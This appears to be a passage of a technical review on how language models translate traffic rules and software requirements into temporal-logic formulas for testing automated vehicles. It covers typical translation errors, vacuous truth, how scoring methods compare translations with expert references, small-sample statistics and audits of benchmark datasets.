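The car ahead must brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a second, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene. If the ego vehicle didn't react, it would later hit the car ahead. Separate clauses require the ego vehicle to avoid the collision, starting 0.6 seconds after the braking becomes noticeable. A gap of just over half a metre is enough, because these clauses are for testing whether the ego vehicle avoids a crash, not whether it keeps a legal following distance. The researchers chose all these numbers themselves.

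Each clause of these "role-typed" specifications names the one road user whose movements it may change. In ordinary STL, "the cars do not touch" is true whether the ego vehicle brakes or the attacker stays away. When Zeng and colleagues removed this restriction, the program often satisfied the formula by moving the attacker back. The share of valid scenarios for cut-ins and braking cars fell from 71% to 1%.

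Six models wrote both STL and ordinary code for 14 of the pre-crash types so that the two could be compared. The ordinary code calculated a loss, a number that gets smaller as the scene comes closer to matching the description.

| Model | Valid attempts with STL | Valid attempts with code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 34 | 5 of 34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 of 42 | 8 of 42 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32 of 168 | 16 of 168 |
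| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64 of 252 | 39 of 252 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 23 of 168 | 26 of 168 |
| Total | 152 of 698 | 100 of 698 |

An attempt was valid if the finished scenario passed two checks and the original scene did not, so a model got no credit for a danger that was already there. The first was a general check that applied to all pre-crash types. In the study's main experiments, such checks covered whether the ego vehicle avoided a collision and whether the attacker stayed on the road and clear of others. The second check tested for the requested type, using criteria that the researchers had written from NHTSA's definitions before the runs.

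The totals favour STL, but the evidence is weaker than they make it look. The comparison fixed in advance covered only the official descriptions of the 12 types that every model ran. STL led by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to +14, so the true difference could be zero. The two methods also used different solvers, since only the STL version kept the attacker and the ego vehicle separate. With a different rule for optimisation step size, the code version reached 124 valid attempts.

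An automatic check of the drafts helped a little. It rejected 111 of the 698 first drafts for faults such as unknown predicates or an ego vehicle that reacted before the danger was visible. Those 111 drafts produced 3 valid scenarios without repair and 15 after the models corrected them.

A scenario can be valid even when the formula behind it is an incorrect translation. Zeng and colleagues show six scenarios that passed the independent checks, but only three satisfied the specifications that had produced them. The models had required the attacker to stay within the ego vehicle's road, which is impossible for a car crossing at a junction. The program came close enough to produce a useful scenario anyway. In 408 of the 543 invalid attempts that reached the solver, the conditions it couldn't satisfy included one about the road.

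Some of the difficulty comes from the situations themselves. Even with the researchers' own specifications, only 13% of attempts at turning scenarios and 15% of attempts at crossing scenarios were valid on nuScenes, the recorded traffic dataset that the six models also worked with.

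## Translation errors and what they do to a test

Most of the incorrect formulas that language models write are syntactically valid, so test software runs them just as it runs correct ones. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) classifies GPT-4's mistakes in translating traffic rules and reports no syntax errors. Wrong logical connectives were the most common mistake, followed by wrong predicates. This ranking is a rough guide because GPT-4 mistranslated only about 13 rules.

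In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each translate 15 requirements from software documents five times. About three-quarters of the 450 formulas were correct. The rest contained 137 errors.

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement left out | 32 |
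| Badly formulated predicate | 29 |
| Formula can be true when the requirement is broken | 23 |
| Missing temporal operator | 18 |
| Predicate defined but never used | 12 |
| Predicate defined in the negative | 8 |
| "If … then" link that the requirement doesn't contain | 7 |
| Operator used wrongly | 6 |
| Grammar | 2 |

Some of these errors are stylistic, such as defining a predicate in the negative, which needn't change what the formula accepts. But grammatical errors are again the smallest category. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern across several studies. Over 90% of the LTL formulas were grammatical, but no study reported an error rate in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks.

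### A rule that never applies

One rule in the TR2MTL dataset begins "At roundabouts and crossroads". It requires the ego vehicle to give way there to a pedestrian crossing the street or a cyclist on its left. Leaving out an exception for a traffic sign, the formula is roughly

G((at_roundabout ∨ at_crossroads) ∧ (pedestrian_crossing ∨ cyclist_on_left) → gives_way)

The English sentence uses "and" because the rule covers both kinds of place, but the formula needs "or" because a car can be in only one of them at a time. Of the five models that Manas and colleagues tried, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made this change.

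Suppose a car drives through a crossroads while a pedestrian is crossing, and never gives way. The table shows four moments in the trace and whether the "if … then" part of each version is true.

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a crossroads | no | yes | yes | no |
| At a roundabout | no | no | no | no |
| Pedestrian crossing | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gives way | no | no | no | no |
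| Version with "or" | true | false | false | true |
| Version with "and" | true | true | true | true |

The car violates the correct formula at moments 2 and 3. It satisfies the version with "and" because it is never at a roundabout and a crossroads at once. The "if" part is never true, so the statement holds whatever the car does, which logicians call vacuous truth. If the map labels every junction as one or the other, no trace can violate this version. Adding pedestrians or running the test a thousand times won't reveal the error, and the test report will show no violations.

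The end of the same rule has the opposite problem. The car must give way to "the pedestrian or cyclist", and the reference formula copies the "or". If the software counts giving way to either one as enough, a car that stops for the cyclist and then cuts across the pedestrian's path will pass. Using one formula for each road user would avoid this.

Some errors with connectives may come from the prompt. Manas and colleagues found that their system did poorly on formulas structured differently from the worked examples. For instance, it did poorly on G(A ∨ B) ∧ C after being given examples of the form G(A ∨ B) ∨ C.

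A time window can also make a formula vacuous. Under Zeng and colleagues' definitions, "always" is true over an interval that contains no moments, and "eventually" is false. Suppose a rule requires a car to stay in the right-hand lane from 10 to 15 seconds after overtaking, but the recording stops after 8 seconds. The car passes even though the requirement was never tested. If the rule instead required the car to be in that lane at some moment in the same period, the car would fail, also without being tested. Zeng and colleagues' software gives the pass a very large positive robustness, so the car appears to have met the untested requirement by an enormous margin.

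### A missing "eventually"

Other errors make a test fail vehicles that behaved correctly. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a navigation system whose output, in a certain mode, "will be set to" one of four values. GPT-4o's formula requires the right output at the moment the mode is active. The experts' formula puts "eventually" before each value, because the system needs time to work out which one applies.

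The ambulance rule shows what this does to a driving test. Take these two versions:

G(ambulance_behind → F[0,5] makes_way)

G(ambulance_behind → makes_way)

Suppose the ambulance arrives at second 10, and the car starts to make way at second 12 and continues until the ambulance has passed. The first version passes the car, because at seconds 10 and 11 the car will make way within five seconds. The second version fails it at both moments. In practice, the second version would fail almost every car, since a car needs time to react and find a gap.

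In this study, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found 98.5% of the predicates but translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly, because it combined the predicates incorrectly.

GPT-4.1's static version of "Stop until the light turns green" also contains an error of time, because it left out the change of light. Translations of one of the German rules about solid white lines contain a subtler omission of this kind. Under that rule, a driver who is still overtaking when a solid line begins must abandon the manoeuvre if it can only continue in the other lane. Zin and colleagues report that only the four-stage prompt explicitly represented the overtaking as already in progress, but their experts still accepted the direct translation from plain English as correct.

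### Fused predicates and swapped arguments

GPT-4 sometimes merged a predicate with one of its arguments, writing stop_in_front(ego) where Manas and colleagues expected in_front(ego, stop). A person can understand the merged version, but the software has no function with that name. In_front also works for any object, while merged predicates would need a separate function for each type, such as stop lines or trucks. Newcomb and Ochoa found a related problem in newer models, which often packed several conditions into one predicate.

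Wrong predicate names can account for most of a model's failures. According to *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o, given five examples, wrote grammatical formulas 78.2% of the time, but only 14.7% of its formulas matched the meaning of the reference. The main cause was that the model invented predicates or used ones that didn't match the list it had received.

Manas and colleagues also count arguments in the wrong order as an error. The order is easy to get wrong. Their dataset contains in_front(stop_line, ego) for a stop line ahead of the car, but their discussion of errors gives in_front(ego, stop) as the correct form. If the first argument is the thing in front, in_front(ego, stop) places the car beyond the line. A rule that requires the car to stop would then apply only after the car had crossed the line.

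### Exceptions, permissions and half a rule

In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, the models did worst on a short requirement that permits a manual override except under two named conditions. Only 17% of the attempts were correct, and only two of the six models produced a correct formula in any of their five attempts. A typical answer from GPT-5-mini permits the override when neither condition holds but doesn't restrict it when one does, even though the exception was meant to restrict those cases.

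A driving rule of the same shape is "vehicles may turn right on red, except where a sign forbids it". The typical mistake and a correct version look like this:

G(red ∧ ¬no_turn_sign → may_turn_right)

G(red ∧ turns_right → ¬no_turn_sign)

A car that turns right past the sign passes the first formula, because the formula's "if" part is false wherever there is a sign. The car fails the second formula, whose "if" part describes what the car does. Replacing may_turn_right with turns_right in the first formula would be worse, because it would turn the permission into a duty, as LawBreaker's formula for green lights does.

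Losing the exception here lets offenders pass the test, because the exception is a prohibition. If an exception instead permits something, such as crossing the stop line to let an ambulance through, a test that omits it can raise a false alarm by failing a lawful driver.

The second-hardest requirement lets the person who started a call talk, while everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered only the speaker or only the listeners, and 27% of attempts were correct. A rule that reserves a lane for buses similarly allows buses and excludes other vehicles. If the formula covers only buses, the test will never fail a car that drives in the bus lane.

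The word "unless" caused a disagreement that is harder to settle. Another of the aerospace requirements prescribes the weighted average of two navigation readings, unless the system switches to a single module or GPS returns. In short form, GPT-4o's formula comes first here and the experts' second:

G(dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps → average)

G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))

Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's formula as wrong, partly because it lacks "until". But "until" requires the ending event to happen, so if GPS never returns, a system that correctly averages both readings for its whole run violates the experts' formula but satisfies GPT-4o's. The experts' formula also requires the average even if both modules shut down before either event, while GPT-4o's doesn't. Neither formula is clearly the better reading of "unless", so at least one of the errors reported in this literature may be partly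 due to the reference formula.

### The five German rules that GPT-4.1 missed

With the four-stage prompt, GPT-4.1 mistranslated five of the 20 rules about solid white lines (rules 5, 11, 17, 19 and 20). Rules 17 and 20 are the two that neither require nor forbid any action by a driver. The other three are ordinary prohibitions.

Rule 5 forbids a driver to start overtaking if the lane is so narrow that overtaking would mean crossing the solid line. Zin and colleagues explain that all three of their methods lost the causal link between the narrow lane and the ban. The link matters because whether a lane is too narrow depends on what is ahead. Code that lists a solid line and a narrow lane as two separate conditions would raise a false alarm when a car passes a motorcycle that leaves plenty of room.

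Rule 11 forbids stopping where the vehicle obstructs traffic or is less than three metres from the line. Only the translation from controlled English was correct.

Rule 19 forbids crossing a solid line at the left-hand edge of the carriageway to park on the verge. Both simpler prompts produced a correct translation, so the four stages can introduce errors as well as remove them. Zin and colleagues don't explain the error, but GPT-4.1 may have assumed, as it did when translating another rule, that a solid white line separates opposing traffic, which isn't true of an edge line.

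### When the scenario is wrong

TARGET, the system that builds scenarios from the Texas Driver Handbook, made mistakes in eight of its 98 forms. Deng and colleagues traced them to four fields: the road type, the behaviour of the vehicles, and the two that describe each vehicle's position. GPT-4 got each of these right at least 98% of the time. The weather, the traffic signs and the oracle had no errors, so a run can have a correct oracle but test the wrong scenario.

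In the position errors, GPT-4 reversed the relation between the car and the intersection, much like swapping two arguments. It sometimes entered "intersection" and "front" to mean that the intersection was in front of the car. In TARGET, these fields give the car's position relative to the intersection, so the correct value is "behind". GPT-4's answer places the car past the intersection, where the test can no longer check a rule about giving way. GPT-4 still did much better than GPT-3.5, which got this relation right only 70% of the time.

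For some rules about changing lanes, GPT-4 failed to infer that the road must have several lanes. The handbook doesn't mention this because a human reader takes it for granted. On a road with a single lane in each direction, the car may have no lane to change into. The rule then never applies, so the run passes vacuously even though the oracle is correct.

GPT-4 also sometimes confused what a vehicle is doing when the scenario starts with what the rule requires it to do. In TARGET the damage was limited, because the oracle has its own field and that field was correct. In a formula, the same confusion can remove the rule altogether. Take "a car approaching a stop sign must stop", with the required behaviour copied into the condition:

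G(approaching_stop_sign ∧ stops → stops)

No car can fail this test, because the statement is true whether or not the car stops. If the car doesn't stop, the "if" part is false, which makes the whole statement true.

### People make these mistakes too

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people misunderstand LTL. The project began when a roboticist introduced the logic at a research talk and made a mistake that the speaker and most of the audience missed. In later survey rounds, students and researchers translated short English sentences, mostly about coloured lights, into formulas. Students got 47% wrong in each of two rounds, and researchers got 28% wrong.

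The most common mistake was to leave out the "always" operator, G. Without it, a test oracle checks speed ≤ 50 only at the first moment of the trace, so a car that starts from a standstill passes however fast it drives afterwards.

"Until" also caused errors. Some people wrote G(red) U ¬red, which is true if the red light is off at the first moment, because "until" then requires nothing of its left-hand side. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, so even specialists can overlook such a case.

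Test recordings end, and a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, looked at finite traces as well. Researchers connected with a symposium on the subject got about a third of the formulas they wrote wrong, although some were working against the clock. Asked to express "red is on exactly once", several wrote

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

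This requires red to be on at some moment and off from then on, but allows anything before that moment. If it were used to test "the car changes lane exactly once", a car that weaved back and forth five times and then stayed in its lane would pass.

One of these researchers and one student wrote G(blue ∧ X ¬blue) for a blue light that alternates between on and off. That formula requires the light to be on at every moment and also off at the next, so no run can satisfy it. An engineer who used it as a test oracle would notice the error within minutes because every run would fail, but a formula that passes every run could go unnoticed for years.

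People and models seem to differ in which errors they make most. In one student round of the 2022 study, 47 answers had a missing or superfluous "always", and only 9 had a wrong connective or symbol. In TR2MTL, GPT-4's most common errors were in connectives and predicates. But the tasks differed, because the students were given the predicates and short sentences, while GPT-4 had to translate long legal sentences.

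Human review doesn't reliably catch the errors either. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) asked 62 people whether a given signal temporal logic specification would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. The participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to accept specifications, including those that allowed the team to lose, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did better but were especially prone to overconfidence.

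Participants had to imagine every plan a specification would allow, which is harder than checking a single traffic rule. But a reviewer looking for violations that a formula misses has to do much the same thing, because they must imagine an unlawful drive that the formula would accept.

### What a parser catches, and what is not an error

The table lists each error's usual effect on a test and the simplest check that can reveal it. "Comparison of meaning" refers to any method, automated or manual, that examines which traces the formula accepts.

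| Error | Usual effect | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket or unknown symbol | The test doesn't run | Parser |
| Invented or fused predicate | The test doesn't run | Check against the predicate list |
| Swapped arguments | The rule applies in the wrong place | Type check, if the arguments are of different kinds |
| "And" for "or" in the condition | Missed violations | Comparison of meaning |
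| Missing "eventually" | False alarms | Comparison of meaning |
| Lost exception | False alarms if it was a permission, missed violations if it was a prohibition | Comparison of meaning |
| Permission turned into a duty | False alarms | Comparison of meaning |
| Required behaviour written into the condition | Missed violations | Comparison of meaning |
| Vague term without a number | The predicate can't run | Attempt to ground the predicate |

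A type check, like the one Zeng and colleagues use for their driving scenarios, verifies that each argument of a predicate is the right kind of thing. It can reject a formula that puts a stop line where a vehicle belongs, but it can't detect that the two arguments in behind(ego, other) have been swapped, because both are vehicles.

A simple program could also flag some suspicious formulas without interpreting them, for example by checking for predicates that are defined but never used. Models produced 12 of these in Newcomb and Ochoa's study. An unused predicate may mean that the formula is missing a condition.

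Two formulas can differ in meaning without either being wrong if the sentence they translate is ambiguous. In one survey round, Greenman and colleagues marked 18 answers as reasonable variants, which were correct for a reading the researchers hadn't intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on at some point or that it switches from off to on. After they reworded some of the questions, the next round had only one such answer. Traffic law can be ambiguous in the same way. A statute that requires drivers to signal before changing lanes may not make clear whether an indicator still on from the previous lane change is enough.

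Comparing formulas also cannot determine which number is right for a vague term. If two engineers choose different distances for the safe_distance predicate that GPT-4.1 left undefined, the comparison can show only that their formulas differ.

This freedom has limits. Manas and colleagues removed ambiguous phrases from some rules before giving them to the models. The StVO allows a driver to go only as fast as constant control of the vehicle permits, and they give "speed less than max_speed_limit" as a more concrete replacement for "under control". A car doing 95 km/h on ice under a limit of 100 satisfies the replacement but quite possibly breaks the law. The statute leaves the safe speed on ice to judgement, so 30 and 40 km/h might both be defensible, but the posted limit isn't, because it doesn't change when the road freezes. A model that translated the edited sentence perfectly would still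 get full marks despite this error.

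## Scoring a translation against an expert-written specification

When a study reports that a model translated 73% of traffic rules correctly, the researchers have usually compared the model's formulas with a reference specification that an expert wrote. The percentage depends on how they compared the two, how many rules they tested and whether the expert's specification was correct.

### Four formulas for one rule

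One rule in the dataset by Manas and colleagues says that a vehicle that wants to overtake should use its turn signal "beforehand for t seconds". With t set to three seconds, their reference formula is

G(overtake → O[0,3] signal)

They write P for the operator written as O in this formula, and define it as true if something held at some past moment within the interval. The table adds three translations that a model might plausibly produce. In the table, "overtake" is assumed to be true only at the moment the car starts to pull out.

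| Version | Formula | When the signal must be on |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | G(overtake → O[0,3] signal) | At some moment in the three seconds before pulling out |
| Rewritten | G(¬overtake ∨ O[0,3] signal) | The same |
| Throughout | G(overtake → H[0,3] signal) | For the whole three seconds before pulling out |
| Afterwards | G(overtake → F[0,3] signal) | At some moment in the three seconds after pulling out |

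Five common measures give these three translations very different scores.

| Measure | Rewritten | Throughout | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No | No | No |
| BLEU, from 0 to 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Components right, out of 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Equivalent according to automata | Yes | No | No |
| Same verdict as the reference, out of 16 short traces | 16 | 2 | 9 |

### Comparing the text

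Exact match requires the two texts to be identical, so "if p then q" does not match "not p, or q", although they have the same meaning. In the robot study by Tagliaferro and colleagues, some queries failed only because they swapped two conditions joined by "and", or named the human and the robot in the opposite order when measuring how far apart they were.

BLEU comes from research on machine translation and gives partial credit for shared wording. It takes the single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four in the candidate and computes the share of each that also occurs in the reference. It then multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. It also lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference. If every operator, bracket, predicate and interval counts as one token, the "throughout" version shares 7 of 8 single tokens, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 runs of four.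 The product is 0.0625, so the score is 0.5.

The "afterwards" version also gets 0.5 because it differs from the reference by one letter, even though it lets a driver wait until after pulling out to signal. The rewritten version accepts exactly the same traces as the reference but gets the lowest score of the three.

Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, tested 30 language models on TLA+, a language for specifying computer systems. They used text similarity only to compare kinds of model, and judged correctness with a parser and a model checker, which explores every state the specified system can reach. Among the open-weight models, at most 26.6% of outputs parsed under any one prompting strategy, and at most 8.6% passed the model checker.

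Correctness checks can also fail for reasons unrelated to meaning. Under three of the four prompting strategies, nothing passed the model checker, which Bisharat and colleagues attribute to failures such as missing modules and conflicting directories.

Component accuracy splits the formula into parts and counts how many match the reference. Here the parts are the outer operator, the condition, the connective, the inner operator, the interval and the required predicate. Each of the three translations has one part wrong and scores 5 out of 6, even though the difference is harmless in one formula and reverses the order of events in another.

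### Comparing the meaning

Software can decide whether two LTLf formulas are equivalent by turning each into an automaton, a machine that reads a trace one moment at a time and ends in an accepting or a rejecting state. It then builds one automaton for the traces that only the reference accepts and another for the traces that only the candidate accepts. If neither accepts any trace, the formulas are equivalent. Saha and colleagues score translations this way with a library called Spot. Software can compare formulas with time limits in the same way once the seconds are converted to a fixed number of steps.

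The method treats every predicate as an unrelated symbol. Manas and colleagues found that their system sometimes wrote "overtake" and sometimes "overtaking", which an automaton treats as different predicates. The software also doesn't exclude impossible combinations by default. If two formulas differ only at a place that is both a roundabout and a crossroads, it counts them as different unless someone specifies that no such place exists.

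The verdict is also all or nothing, so a formula that requires a signal for 2.9 seconds instead of three fails just like one that omits the signal requirement entirely. Researchers who want a graded score can compare verdicts on a sample of traces.

The 16 traces in the table show how much that score depends on the sample. Each has four readings of the signal, taken one second apart, with the last as the car pulls out. The reference accepts every trace except the one in which the signal is never on. The "throughout" version accepts only the one in which it is always on, so it agrees with the reference on just two traces. The "afterwards" version scores 9 because the traces end too early to reveal its fault. If the sample were ordinary drives, of which one in a hundred included overtaking, all three translations would agree with the reference on at least 99% of them.

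Saha and colleagues use a stricter score, the Jaccard distance, to measure how far apart two formulas are:

distance = 1 − (traces both accept) / (traces at least one accepts)

The distance leaves out the traces that both formulas reject. For the reference and the "throughout" version, the distance on the 16 traces is 1 − 1/15, or 0.93. Saha and colleagues note that short traces can make different formulas look alike, so they increased the length until the distances stopped changing. Driving data may need long traces, because at ten steps a second, a ten-step trace is too short to distinguish a two-second signalling duty from a three-second one.

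### When nobody can prove equivalence

Automata can't determine whether two specifications are equivalent in more expressive languages, such as ordinary program code. Researchers can try to prove equivalence instead, but the attempt may fail only because the prover is too weak.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, ran into this problem with specifications of small programs. For 29 programs, they had a human-written and a model-written specification that had both passed their tests. They proved 9 of the pairs equivalent. For 3 more, the proof succeeded in only one direction, but they judged those pairs equivalent after reading them. The other 17 remained unresolved, so the true share of equivalent pairs could be anywhere from 41% to 100%. Counting only completed proofs would give a score of 31%.

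Yang and colleagues score specifications on concrete cases. Each program has about 756 correct input-output pairs on average, and 10 incorrect ones. A specification passes if a prover can show that it accepts every correct pair and can't show that it accepts any incorrect one. The same method would suit traffic rules written as code, with lawful and unlawful driving traces as the cases.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the six models tested, wrote specifications that passed for 46 of 164 programs. The experts' own specifications passed for only 50, which shows that much of the low score came from the proof step. The same model had to find the proofs, and it often failed.

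### Letting a model or a person decide

A language model can also judge whether two formulas are equivalent. Tagliaferro and colleagues instructed the model to accept reordered conditions, symmetrical distances and small differences in a simulation's time bound, but to reject serious confusions, such as "this can happen" in place of "this always holds".

The judge accepted 31 of the 44 queries that compiled but didn't match the expert's text. It accepted all 25 from the factory scenario but only 6 of the 19 from the other two. Tagliaferro and colleagues say many of the factory queries were valid alternatives, for example checking that a sequence of actions was complete instead of checking the robot's coordinates. That may be right, but they don't report comparing the judge with human markers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also both translator and judge, so it could have approved its own misreadings.

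Tolerating small differences in time may be harmless when the time bound only limits how long a simulation runs. But time can be part of what a traffic rule requires, and a judge with the same instructions might accept a two-second signal when the rule calls for three seconds.

Human graders can accept different wording while still requiring the correct numbers. Manas and colleagues counted a translation as wrong if it had a missing or wrong temporal operator, a wrong predicate or connective, arguments in the wrong order, or a grammar error. They accepted a differently written formula if it used the correct predicates and had the same meaning.

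The markers also treated right_of(ego, other) and left_of(other, ego) as equivalent, which an automaton would not do without extra information. The two are equivalent when both cars are travelling in the same direction. But if the software defines left and right by each car's own direction of travel, two cars facing each other at a junction can each be on the other's right. The equivalence then fails at junctions, where giving way to the right matters.

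### A wrong answer that may be the better translation

Every measure in the table compares the candidate with the reference, not with the sentence. Suppose a car turns on its signal at second 9 and starts to pull out at second 10. With t = 3, the relevant period runs from second 7 to second 10.

| | Signal on during seconds 7 to 9 | Signal on during seconds 9 to 10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, "at some moment" | No | Yes | Pass |
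| "Throughout" version | No | Yes | Fail |
| English rule, "for" three seconds | No | Yes | Broken, on its ordinary reading |

The driver signalled for one second, but the rule requires three. The "throughout" version detects this violation, while the reference does not. Under the marking scheme of Manas and colleagues, the "throughout" version still counts as an error because it uses the wrong temporal operator. Comparing the two formulas with an automaton would also mark it as an error, because they differ.

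"For t seconds" usually means throughout the t seconds, but a translation with that meaning would lose the mark. The reference's author may have understood the phrase as the period in which the driver has to signal at some point. The pair was also one of the two worked examples in the prompt, so the prompt already included "for t seconds" translated as "at some moment" before the model translated anything.

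Both formulas also wrongly fail some drivers if "overtake" stays true for the whole manoeuvre. A driver who signals for three seconds, pulls out, switches the signal off and takes six seconds to pass would satisfy the English rule. The "throughout" version fails this driver as soon as the signal goes off, and the reference fails them about three seconds later. A predicate that is true only at the start of the manoeuvre would fix both formulas.

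### Counting fields or counting rules

The unit scored, whether a single field or a whole form, can change a result as much as the choice of measure. Deng and colleagues' system TARGET, which turns handbook rules into driving scenarios, fills in a form with 11 kinds of field. They report how often each field was right and how many of the 98 forms had no errors. The averages in the table give each kind of field equal weight.

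| Version | Lowest field | Average field | Forms with no error, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.9% | 91.0% | About 30 |
| GPT-4, extraction only | 91.8% | 97.9% | 71 |
| GPT-4, with a consistency check | 93.4% | 98.2% | 73 |
| GPT-4, full pipeline | 98.0% | 99.4% | 90 |

With extraction alone, GPT-4 filled in each type of field correctly at least 91.8% of the time, but more than a quarter of the forms contained an error because the errors were spread across many forms. The full pipeline raised average field accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, but it raised the share of error-free forms from 72% to 92%.

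The gap is clearest for GPT-3.5, which averaged 91% but made at least one error in about two-thirds of its forms. Easy fields also raise the average. Every model, even the older GPT-3, got the weather and the time of day right in all 98 forms, so those two fields don't help distinguish better models from worse ones.

A tester runs whole scenarios, so the number of error-free forms is the more useful figure, but it doesn't reflect how serious an error is. A wrong road marking may not affect a test about giving way, while a wrong position can put the car beyond the junction before the test starts.

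### What 48 rules can show

Small test sets leave a wide margin of error. GPT-4 scored 72.91% in the study by Manas and colleagues, which corresponds to 35 correct answers if the test set had 48 rules. That size also fits the study's other ten percentages. The 95% interval for 35 out of 48 runs from about 59% to 83%. Each rule is worth 2.1 percentage points, so four questionable references like the one for signalling could move the score by more than 8 points.

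The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes the rules are a random sample. Manas and colleagues chose their rules rather than drawing them at random, and those rules give little coverage to exceptional driving situations, so the success rate on a whole traffic code could fall outside the interval.

Some comparisons are informative despite these limits. For example, GPT-4 improved from 21 to 35 correct rules when the examples included reasoning. The paper doesn't report results for each rule, but even if the two sets of correct answers overlapped as little as possible, chance would produce such a lopsided result less than 4% of the time. Including the reasoning therefore probably helped.

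The ranking of the models is much less certain. In the results table, GPT-4 got 35 rules right and GPT-3.5 got 32, although the paper's text describes GPT-3.5 as the most accurate. Even if GPT-4 got every rule right that GPT-3.5 did, plus three more, all three differences would favor the same model by chance a quarter of the time.

The comparison by Zin and colleagues is smaller still. Their four-stage prompt translated 15 of 20 rules correctly, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 89%. The direct prompt for plain English was tested on the same rules, so only the five on which the two prompts differed help determine which was better. The four-stage prompt was correct on four of these and the direct prompt on one.

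If the prompts were equally good, each of these five rules would be like a coin toss. Five tosses have 32 possible outcomes, and 12 of them are splits of four to one or more uneven, in either direction. The exact version of McNemar's test gives p = 12/32 = 0.375. Even a five-to-zero split would have given p = 0.0625, so five differences were too few to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Compared with controlled English, the four-stage prompt did better on six rules and worse on two, which gives p = 0.29.

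The four stages may still help. Three times as many rules with the same pattern would give 12 wins to 3 losses, and p = 0.035. A larger study could also hide from the markers which prompt produced each translation. Zin and colleagues don't mention doing so, and the four-stage answers are easy to recognise if the markers also see the scene descriptions and explanations.

### An audit of the standard benchmarks

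Larger benchmarks reduce the role of chance, but only if their references are correct. Saha and colleagues checked four widely used datasets of English sentences paired with formulas before testing NeuroSTAR on them.

In one collection, 76 of the 100 test pairs also appeared in the training data, so a system could score well by memorizing answers. Saha and colleagues removed these duplicates. The scores reported afterward, 94.1% and 76.5%, are consistent with a test set of 17 sentences, in which each answer changes the score by almost 6 points. Across the four collections, they removed another 18 pairs because the formula was wrong, was always true or always false, or changed its meaning on finite traces.

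Ambiguity was more common. One instruction is for a robot to go first to one place, then to another and stay there. Under the reference formulas, the robot may pass through the second place on its way to the first. Saha and colleagues think the writer probably chose the word "first" for a reason, which would make this a violation. They removed 60 pairs for which the strict and loose readings gave different formulas, or 31% of the two collections affected.

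In seven other sentences, they replaced an unclear reference such as "there" with the name of the place. In one original sentence, the robot was not to visit place 1 before place 2, and afterwards had to enter "there" and remain. It was clear only from the reference formula that "there" meant place 1.

AdaRule learns translation guidelines from a benchmark's training pairs. The table compares it with an ordinary five-example prompt on a collection built from eight sentence patterns. Removing the ambiguous pairs reversed the ranking of the two methods.

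| Method | With ambiguous sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| AdaRule | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Ordinary prompt | 76.5% | 97.4% |

AdaRule could learn from the training pairs that the reference writers preferred the loose reading. On the original collection, matching that preference counted as translation skill, and a model that translated the sentences strictly lost marks, as the "throughout" version of the signalling rule did.

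The cleaned benchmarks are also far easier than traffic law. Saha and colleagues ran two models at two settings to generate four formulas for each sentence. All four had the same meaning for 86.7% of the sentences in a collection of robot instructions, but for only 25.0% of those in sections of Virginia's driving code. The average Jaccard distance between the formulas rose from 0.043 to 0.472.

### How far experts agree

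Disagreement among experts limits any score against a single reference. If two experts working separately wrote equivalent formulas for 80% of rules, a model that reproduced one expert's work perfectly would score 80% against the other's. A score of 73% can't be interpreted without knowing that limit, and neither Manas and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues report it. For TARGET, all the authors wrote their own version of each form, reviewed one another's work and agreed on a final version. Their first drafts could have been used to calculate an agreement rate, but the paper gives only the final version.

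Published formulas suggest that agreement would be low wherever the law is vague. For example, the three expert versions of the safe-distance rule require different gaps at the same speed, so an equivalence check against any one of them would mark the other two wrong.

In an experiment they presented in April 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Greg Conti and John Nelson tested whether people agree on a rule as seemingly clear as a speed limit (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, they asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement, using the speeds a sensor had recorded in a car during an hour-long commute. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, describes the participants as computer science students and gives the limit as 55 miles per hour.

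The speed limit was clear, but the programmers still had to decide what counted as one offence. In Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers describe the choice between counting every reading above the limit as a separate offence and counting consecutive readings as one. With one reading a second, a minute of speeding is 60 offences under the first approach and 1 under the second. If the driver drops below the limit for one second halfway through, the counts become 59 and 2.

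The formula G(speed ≤ 55) does not capture this disagreement. Both programmers could write it, and comparing their versions with an automaton would show no difference, because the car fails either way. Their reports would still differ by a factor of up to 60, which matters once someone sets an acceptable rate of violations, as Britain's "acceptably low risk" test implies.

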